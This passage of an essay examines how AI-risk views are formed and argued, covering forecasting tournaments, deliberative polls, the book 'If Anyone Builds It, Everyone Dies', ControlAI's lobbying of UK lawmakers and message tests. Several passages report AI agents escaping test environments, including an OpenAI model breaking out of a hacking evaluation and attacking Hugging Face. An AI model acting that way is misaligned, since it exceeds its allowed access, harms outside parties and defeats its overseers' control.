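The two groups reached these numbers by reasoning differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. I don't know what a campaigner could say in an advertisement, or even a book, to move someone from one starting point to the other.

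The sceptics did say that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views. There have been some alarming ones since. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions numerous incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped their test environments and got into other companies' internal systems. These incidents are the type of evidence the sceptics asked for, though they aren't the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown.

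People may also agree on what to do about a risk without agreeing on how likely it is. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts in the tournament both gave AI the largest share when they imagined dividing an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. One sceptic in the later project said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. A campaigner who wants precautions may waste effort trying to raise such a person's estimate.

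### What has happened to the forecasts since

The tournament's estimates are now dated, because participants made them before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the forecasts on the 38 questions that had been settled. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts had given 8.6%.

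The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like renewable energy, so the data don't show that the worried side was right. The more accurate individuals didn't hold any particular view about long-term risk, so campaigners on either side can't honestly claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question uses a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers about AI's impact by 2040 from the same people nine months apart:

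| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, this time mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. No one was paying them to persuade each other. The most likely reason for the change is that they had watched nine months of AI progress, which would fit the sceptics' preference for demonstrations over theory. But the question was about how much AI will matter, and someone can expect it to matter as much as electricity without expecting it to cause any deaths.

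The superforecasters' dates have changed too. In 2022 they expected advanced AI in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 and experts gave 2050 for AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century. The definitions differ, so the years aren't directly comparable, but the superforecasters no longer expect a longer wait than the experts do.

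Even these forecasts aged quickly. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians fell between three and four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

### Giving ordinary citizens the time

Most of the public has no worked-out position to defend, so discussion might move them more than it moved the forecasters. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite some of them to a meeting that often lasts a weekend. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. They talk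 in small groups with a moderator, agree on questions and put them to experts who disagree with each other, then answer the original survey again. In a good design, the organisers also survey a comparison group that didn't attend.

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer than a deliberative poll. Organisers draw perhaps a hundred people by lottery, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members meet over several weekends and vote on recommendations for politicians, whereas a deliberative poll measures participants' opinions without asking them to reach a decision together.

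In October 2023, Meta, which develops AI models, and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford held a deliberative poll on AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot may act like a human if users know what it is. Superintelligence and self-improving AI weren't on the agenda.

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is more recent and deals with AI safety, but it was neither a deliberative poll nor an assembly. In it, 746 people helped divide a budget among four priorities. On the topic of AI and privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three procedures. In one, they argued their case in a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then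 argued on their behalf. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI, which wrote the policy. People's views shifted under all three procedures, and shifted more when people took part in the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them.

That is some evidence that taking part matters. But the participants had no other humans to talk to and no experts to question, and choosing between privacy measures is very different from deciding whether anyone should build self-improving AI. We still don't know how a random sample of citizens would answer that question after a weekend of study.

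### Who writes the briefing?

Critics of these methods worry that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. Organisers reply that people from opposing sides check the material, participants can question experts from both sides, and anyone can read the briefing afterwards.

These precautions should catch false statements and missing arguments, but they might not catch something that looks as harmless as a list of odds. During the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people the true odds of eight to ten unlikely events and asked again. Their median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers later removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest odds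 still on it.

A briefing on self-improving AI could reasonably include such a list because people are bad with small probabilities, or just as reasonably leave it out because it prompts them to think of tiny numbers. Both versions would be accurate, but they might produce opposite headlines. The safest course would be to give each version to a randomly chosen half of the participants and publish both results.

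Balance is also harder to define when experts differ as much as they do about AI. Giving the 0.12% camp and the 20% camp equal time may misrepresent how many experts hold each view. An adversarial collaboration could help, because sceptics and worried experts who have spent eight weeks learning to state each other's case would be well placed to write a briefing together.

Critics also object that participants stop resembling the public once they know more than it does. Fishkin answers that this is the purpose, because an ordinary poll already shows what people think without much information. I find that convincing as long as organisers describe the result properly. If most participants support a halt after a weekend of study, organisers can honestly report that, but not that the public supports a halt. A politician who relied on the second claim might misjudge voters.

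Another problem is that a few hundred people can't shift national opinion by changing their own minds, so organisers hope that other citizens and politicians will take notice. Their favourite example is Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in 2018 by about two to one. The assembly may have helped to persuade them, or it may have reflected a change that was already under way.

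Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could let far more people take part, since an agent can attend discussions that its owner has no time for. Most participants would still rather have spoken for themselves. Agents also create a new way for the process to be unfair. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, the final budget ended up closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or spoke later. Results also depended on which company's model the agent ran on. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or on personal stories and emotion made no significant difference.

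## Saying the worst outright: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Deliberation takes weeks and reaches a few hundred people at a time. Some campaigners who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think the debate would change faster if people who share that fear said so in public. They think many of their colleagues privately expect a catastrophe but describe milder risks to politicians. Two of these campaigners, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, that humans would be in the way of whatever goals it ended up with, and that the only safe course is not to build it.

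### Is silence a form of lying?

The harshest attack on discretion came two years before the book, in Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They described an argument they kept hearing from people who work on AI safety. These people said it would be wonderful if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can) stopped, but it won't, so it is better to ask for something achievable. They thought that calling for a halt falls outside the Overton window, the range of opinions the public will take seriously, and that anyone who did so would not be listened to when making a more modest proposal. They concluded that they should be tactical, while avoiding outright lies.

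Leahy and Alfour replied that this is lying anyway. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that without a halt there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. In public they keep quiet about this and speak up for something milder.
3. Their audience predictably concludes that they think AI companies can acceptably carry on.
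4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards or stop if their models become too dangerous. Safety researchers praised these policies loudly. Leahy and Alfour said that people then repeatedly told them that most of the field disagreed with a halt.

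Some commenters denied the first premise. One roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35% as things stood, 25% if an executive order paused the training of bigger models, 5% with a good regulator enforcing something like the scaling policies, and 3% if the whole world stopped for at least ten years, starting with hardware. Someone with those estimates can campaign for a regulator without hiding their views. The essay had also accused Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, of the "loudest silence". Someone who was evidently Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer.

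The definition of lying met more resistance. One commenter takes an iron supplement every week and seldom mentions it, which predictably leaves other people with a false belief. The commenter suggested a correction based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation expect one another to say what is relevant. On that view, leaving out a fact is deceptive only if listeners could reasonably expect to hear it. This excuses the commenter's silence about the supplements, but it does little to excuse someone who advises a senator about AI, thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years, and mentions only bioweapons.

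Another commenter noted that people who campaign for cuts in nuclear weapons aren't lying when they don't add that world peace would be better. But everybody knows they think so, and the commenter conceded that this is less true of AI.

A commenter who had talked to people in AI policy thought many of them warn about AI-designed bioweapons, which they do fear, although they worry more about an AI takeover. The commenter didn't consider this lying, but said it would be lying to play down the takeover risk when asked about it directly. Another reader cited a Senate hearing where they thought Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had misrepresented his real views. Senator Gary Peters asked him how much risk AGI poses and how soon, and Matheny said he didn't know and recommended safety tests and oversight of computing power. But the reader was guessing at Matheny's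 private beliefs, and an honest person without a firm estimate would say the same thing.

The essay is weakest on the tacticians' motives. Leahy and Alfour accused them of "lying for personal gain", by which they meant gaining influence. A sympathetic commenter objected that most people would take the phrase to mean selfishness, though the tacticians may want influence for everyone's benefit. The accusation is therefore predictably misleading by the essay's own definition.

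Even with Grice's correction, the argument implies that much ordinary campaigning is wrong. If the engineer at the town meeting left out her one-in-twenty chance of disaster, she would be deceiving her audience, because anyone voting on her project would expect to hear about it.

### Soares's case for courage

Soares argued less from ethics than from results. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025, he wrote that listeners notice whether speakers seem ashamed of an opinion and treat the opinion accordingly. In his view, speakers who present extinction as an obvious, serious threat will get a better hearing than those who seem embarrassed to bring it up. He added that they can ask dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

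This advice combines candour with persuasion. It asks people to say what they believe, but also to say it with an air of plain good sense because listeners respond to that. The appeal to authority also needs care, because many of those laureates and executives have said that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is a much weaker claim than that superintelligence would kill everyone.

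On the book's website, Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gave four reasons why people who fear extinction shouldn't steer the conversation to job loss, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use:

- It isn't honest, and people are good at spotting this. Arguments about an issue that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong.
- It is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations about superintelligence go better than conversations about deepfakes.
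- Solving the smaller problems won't solve the big one. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism do little to stop companies from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

The points about remedies and time will persuade only someone who already believes that superintelligence may come soon and would be lethal. The point about honesty applies only to speakers who consider the smaller issue secondary. An economist who fears unemployment more than extinction, for example, will sound sincere about jobs. But people who disagree about the danger could still test the claim that frankness gets a better reception.

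### Endorsements, a dinner and a vetoed bill

Soares's main evidence for that claim was the advance praise for the book, and he was unusually open about how he and Yudkowsky had collected it. They emailed celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey out of the blue and got few replies. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. But of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave qualified support and one had no time. People they had a remote personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. Soares couldn't give a complete count because the team's table for tracking requests "quickly devolved into chaos".

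Five out of seven is impressive, but seven is too few to estimate the share of enthusiasts in the profession precisely. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, that share could have been anywhere from about 30% to 96%.

What the endorsers agreed to matters more. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Bernanke recommended it as an account of risks that AI "could pose". Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, said the issue demanded attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the US military's AI centre, was the qualified supporter. He wrote that he was sceptical that current development would lead to extinction, but that this might be a failure of imagination and prudent precautions made sense anyway. These responses are good evidence that respectable people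 will publicly support a blunt book, but they can't show that bluntness worked better than caution, since nobody sent a comparable group a milder book.

The book's title may even have made endorsements more necessary. One reader of *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* said that the title makes people check whether cranks wrote the book, and that praise from well-known names is a quick way to reassure them.

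Soares also described a dinner with an elected official, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that recursive self-improvement, which he thought could start in as little as three years, would lead to a superintelligence that wiped out humanity. The story illustrates needless timidity, but it isn't evidence that blunt speech persuades, because the official already held the blunt view.

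SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends of his were drafting it, he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to make the bill tougher, but they didn't. The legislature weakened the bill further and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been wrong, since a slightly less controversial bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had complained that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would protect established companies from new rivals. Soares concluded that politicians hadn't understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat. He thought this was natural, because the bill asked for annual reports, and people who believed everyone was about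 to die would be unlikely to ask for those.

Soares conceded that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views". The veto would support one view over the other only if it was more likely under that view, and a bill can fail either because it sounds too alarming or because it doesn't sound alarming enough. Critics have asked whose mind a stronger bill would have changed, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it would presumably have fought harder. Soares recalls telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate, though he says this could be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, the two sides were partly judging the bill by different goals, since the drafters wanted a law and Soares wanted people to believe in the danger.

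Soares and his friends have disagreed about other evidence in the same way. When Cruz dismissively asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity, the friends took the tone as a bad sign, but Soares took the question as a good one because the senator had at least started to think about the danger. Soares has a point, but if a dismissive question counts as progress, it's hard to say what would count as failure. Yudkowsky's scale of future shock had the same fault. The drafter eventually conceded that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept. They remained unsure whether a bolder SB 1047 would have done better, because what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

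### ControlAI's briefings

A British campaign has tested blunt speech on a larger scale. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the 140 introductory briefings García Martínez gave up to February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. She asked them to support a statement that began by citing the risk of extinction from AI. The MPs and staffers who saw it early on had all told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

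They were wrong. The table combines her account with figures from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza).

| Date | UK supporters of the statement | Lawmakers briefed in all countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | just over 100 | |
| January 2026 | more than 110 | more than 200 |
| March 2026 | | 279 |
| May 2026 | 125 | |

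ControlAI's undated web page *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 125 UK supporters and more than 400 lawmakers briefed. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings held by May, about 78 of the 125 signatures followed a meeting. The other supporters signed by email or before their meeting started, perhaps because colleagues or constituents had already made the case to them.

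ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month in its first year and about five a month from then until May, although García Martínez wrote that support had started to spread from one parliamentarian to the next at an increasing pace. The most receptive politicians may have signed early, or the group may have turned to more ambitious requests. She was also referring to debates, newspaper articles and questions to ministers, which did become more frequent.

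The statement is also much milder than the book's title. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ends with a request for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez explains that her team moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better. Soares says there may be no time for this kind of gradual persuasion. It needn't be dishonest, provided the briefers didn't conceal their eventual aim, and García Martínez's firmest advice to other campaigners is "don't lie".

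lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, and ranked it at or near the top for speed. They disclosed that they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. The ranking depends on which supporters one counts. ControlAI took 16 months to win 93 supporters at Westminster, of whom only about half were MPs and the rest were peers. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, gained the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months. But it had a wealthy chairman and a cause that was already popular, while ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and a subject few members had heard of.

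None of the eight campaigns can show whether the word "extinction" helped. ControlAI would have needed to test it against a statement about a lesser harm, used in a randomly chosen half of its briefings. García Martínez herself credits other causes too, including a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

The briefings have led to parliamentary action. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, was leading a push for such recognition through ControlAI. Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development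 of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. By September, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government answered that a ban wasn't the right approach.

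ControlAI has had most of its success with politicians who can't decide government policy. In official records up to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI.

### What the book has changed

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* records that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. One reader of that post noticed how few Amazon reviews the book had and asked what the ranking meant. The ranking doesn't show how many copies were sold, and it partly measures how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed, because Soares had asked MIRI's supporters to order early so that the book would enter the lists. On the day of publication, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release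 day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions and possibly free copies.

Penguin, the British publisher, advertises the book as a *Guardian* and *New Statesman* book of the year. A year after publication, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the people who had praised the book, and reported that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January. This was some progress, since Soares had written in 2025 that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public.

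An effect on public opinion is much harder to find. YouGov found that 22% of Americans agree with the claim in the title, but there is no earlier poll to compare this with, and Pew's measure of concern barely rose in the year after publication. Soares's Harvard audience did become more worried, but they had chosen to attend.

Politicians have changed more visibly. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, which is close to what the book recommends.

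We can't safely credit the book with this, because much else happened that year. Five weeks after publication, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Bannon among the signatories too. The break-ins by escaped AI agents followed in the summer. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) connected the American and British bills with growing fears of AI escaping human control. A week later, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn attention to AI safety.

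Sanders and Casar also point to events in explaining their proposed ban. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions frightening new stories about Big Tech "nearly every day". The book may still have mattered by giving people a ready explanation of those stories and a policy to ask for. MIRI could have tested this cheaply by sending copies to a randomly chosen half of congressional offices and then counting how many members in each half spoke about superintelligence.

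### If the claim is wrong

Apart from whether blunt speech works, some critics think that what Yudkowsky and Soares say is untrue. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story the AI industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

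This may be a fair description of some executives, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want those executives to stop. A claim's usefulness to the industry also doesn't make it false. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

A more serious charge is that the book is overconfident. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, notes that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a case that its authors' circle had mostly worked out between 2005 and 2008, long before today's AI systems existed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalled asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and being told "moral clarity". He wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused.

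People can be sincere and still be wrong. Sceptics and worried experts spent eight weeks debating AI risk, and although both groups were equally sincere, they still disagreed widely at the end, so at least one group is badly wrong. If it is the worried group, a campaign that persuades more of its members to speak out will spread the mistake, and talking as if the danger were obvious, as Soares recommends, will make the mistake harder to notice.

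A statement can therefore be blunt without being candid. Somebody who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, but could honestly call a one-in-four chance of extinction outrageous. They might also hesitate to demand a halt without saying what kind, because a badly designed one could make things worse. Shanahan's endorsement may be the most candid the book received, because he said what he doubted, why he might be mistaken and what he would do despite his doubt.

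### Who can move the Overton window?

Other opponents accept that the danger is real but think that talking about extinction makes advocates less influential. Campaigners who have tested messages on the public report that extinction is their weakest theme. The commenter who had talked to people in AI policy found that established advocates in Washington worry about newcomers "poisoning the well". A staffer who thinks the first visitors are fools will be slower to listen when a more experienced group brings a similar proposal six months later. The same commenter had heard second-hand of someone who lost standing by admitting they feared an AI takeover.

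These, like Soares's dinner, are only anecdotes, and the British staffers' confident prediction about the word "extinction" was wrong. But an advocate who loses standing may never find out, since people in government tend to stay polite in the meeting and laugh about it afterwards. García Martínez demands far more evidence before changing a core message than a peripheral one, which protected ControlAI from bad advice but would also delay correcting a real mistake.

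A third view is that nobody can foresee these effects well enough to plan around them. Suppose an advocate talks about bioweapons now to make superintelligence easier to discuss in three years. She has to predict how politicians will react, how her opponents will use that reaction, and how journalists will report the quarrel, while all of them try to outguess one another. In 2020, some American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" partly hoping it would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Instead, Republicans pinned the slogan on moderate Democrats, who spent years disowning it.

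That example counts equally against elaborate caution and against predictions that speaking boldly will change which views are acceptable. Leahy and Alfour made such a prediction when they told their colleagues "you are the Overton window". The release of ChatGPT probably did more to make extinction a respectable topic than anyone's choice of words.

Plain speech can be justified without such a forecast. It also lets an advocate find out which of her beliefs people reject, and some of their objections may be right. If she talks only about bioweapons, she won't hear their objections to her other beliefs.

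## Leading with jobs and children: message tests by AI safety campaigners

Many campaigners who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of superintelligence think extinction is a bad subject to open with. They would rather start with worries people already have, such as losing a job or seeing a child grow attached to a chatbot, and use the resulting public pressure to win rules that also make a catastrophe less likely. Soares argues that this backfires because audiences notice when a speaker is really worried about something else. The campaigners point to message tests, in which researchers show people rival messages and measure which one persuades or engages them most.

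*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for leading with jobs and children. Most people tell pollsters they favour regulating AI, but in a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation in June 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When voters don't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide it, so Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would get people to act.

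### Why extinction might put people off

One of the paper's three psychological explanations is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. If so, a phrase like "everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but most will then find a reason to dismiss it.

People also badly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows to 1,024 times its original size in ten years, but someone who assumes the first year's increase simply repeats will expect 11 times. A forecast in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives. A parent can more easily picture a teenager confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has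 experienced.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The research they draw on also varies in quality and relevance. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, even if they are well educated and know about the bias, but a campaigner can avoid the problem by giving a date instead of describing a curve. The research on personal reference is mainly about memory. People remember a word better if they have considered whether it describes them, but that is weak evidence that personal reference would make them want to sign a petition.

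Terror management theory has the weakest evidence behind it. In a project called Many Labs 4, a group of laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and found no sign of the effect, though some of the theory's defenders dispute the analysis.

The idea that people avoid reminders of death also fits poorly with the paper's other evidence. In August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" surged after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot before killing himself. The story is a stark reminder of death, yet people searched for it. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the interest to parents and teenagers being able to imagine themselves in the story. That is plausible, but if they are right, people's attention depends mainly on personal connection, and avoidance of death explains little of it.

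They give a similar explanation for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion even though its subject was as terrible as any AI catastrophe. They argue that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, people can take a catastrophe seriously once something like it has happened, and the difficulty with AI may be that nothing like an AI catastrophe had happened until recently.

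### Picking the best and worst of four messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes, all kept to a similar length. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message that people pick as most compelling and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

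| Theme | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling, largely because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth.

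Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance can't easily explain large differences between messages. Generalising from three messages to a whole theme is riskier. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for the mental health theme, whose other two messages averaged about zero. Three lines about extinction are too few to show that every such line would fail, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of writing.

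MaxDiff also measures only how messages compare with each other. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the wins and losses cancel out across the 18 messages. Some messages would score above zero and others below it whether all 18 moved people to act or none did. Campaigners therefore can't tell from the ranking how many people a message about extinction would move.

Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Their test recorded which messages respondents called compelling. It didn't measure their beliefs before and after, or require them to sign anything. In the AI Impacts polls, whether people called a message compelling was a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

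The paper's own focus groups showed a hint of the same problem. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting people to agree than at getting them to protest.

The ranking also depends on which themes were tested. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 people how much they worried about 16 possible problems with AI. They worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, while most of the other problems, including job losses, scored close together. None of these top three was a theme in the MaxDiff test. If scams had been included, campaigners might now recommend leading with them.

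Trippenbach and colleagues think timing also helped the jobs messages, because inflation and the cost of living made them feel more urgent. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) supports this, reporting that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system already rigged for the elite. If so, the jobs messages might work less well in an economic boom.

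### Willingness to act

A British trial was designed to test whether messages lead people to act, which is closer to what campaigners need to know. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had noticed a "mobilization gap": majorities worry about AI and support regulation, but hardly anyone demonstrates or joins a campaign. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a trial in which different groups would read about different harms, and researchers would then measure both their intentions and actions such as signing a petition.

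The lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a newcomer to AI safety, reports that human extinction was the harm that made people least willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The finding agrees with the American test, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence. But willingness was self-reported, and the lab had warned in its proposal that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise anyone outside it.

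The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew only about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. This is weak evidence about the message, since turnout also depends on a group's size, money and experience. Judging the message by turnout would require a comparison with a march about jobs organised by a similar group.

Extinction could be a good subject for a meeting with an MP and a bad one for a leaflet. It did badly with the British public while ControlAI was collecting more than a hundred signatures from British parliamentarians for a statement that mentions it. The parliamentarians had a personal briefing, and rare disasters are part of their job. Signing a statement is also a smaller commitment for them than a day of marching is for a member of the public.

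The trial does not rule out that talking about extinction affects the public. Wilson reports that after a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, 52% of readers in his pilot study said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Like his other study, the pilot had no comparison group, so the true effects are probably much smaller. Still, Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments also found that warnings of extinction raised people's ratings of the danger. These results are compatible if the warnings shift beliefs a little without making people feel they should act.

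### Company bosses and a real escape

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of the test environment during an evaluation of their hacking abilities and had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The full story came out while Engagious, an American research firm, was testing messages on AI risk.

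Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, one in late July and one in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they are reacting from moment to moment. Engagious recommends taking the audience through four stages:

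1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the attack on Hugging Face as the example.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat on its own.
4. Government action, such as federal testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

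The July script, which had no escaped AI, tried to make catastrophe believable by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious doesn't say why, but conservatives may have distrusted these men in particular or suspected that they had something to gain. Either way, the result counts against Soares's advice to ask doubters what they know that the heads of AI companies don't.

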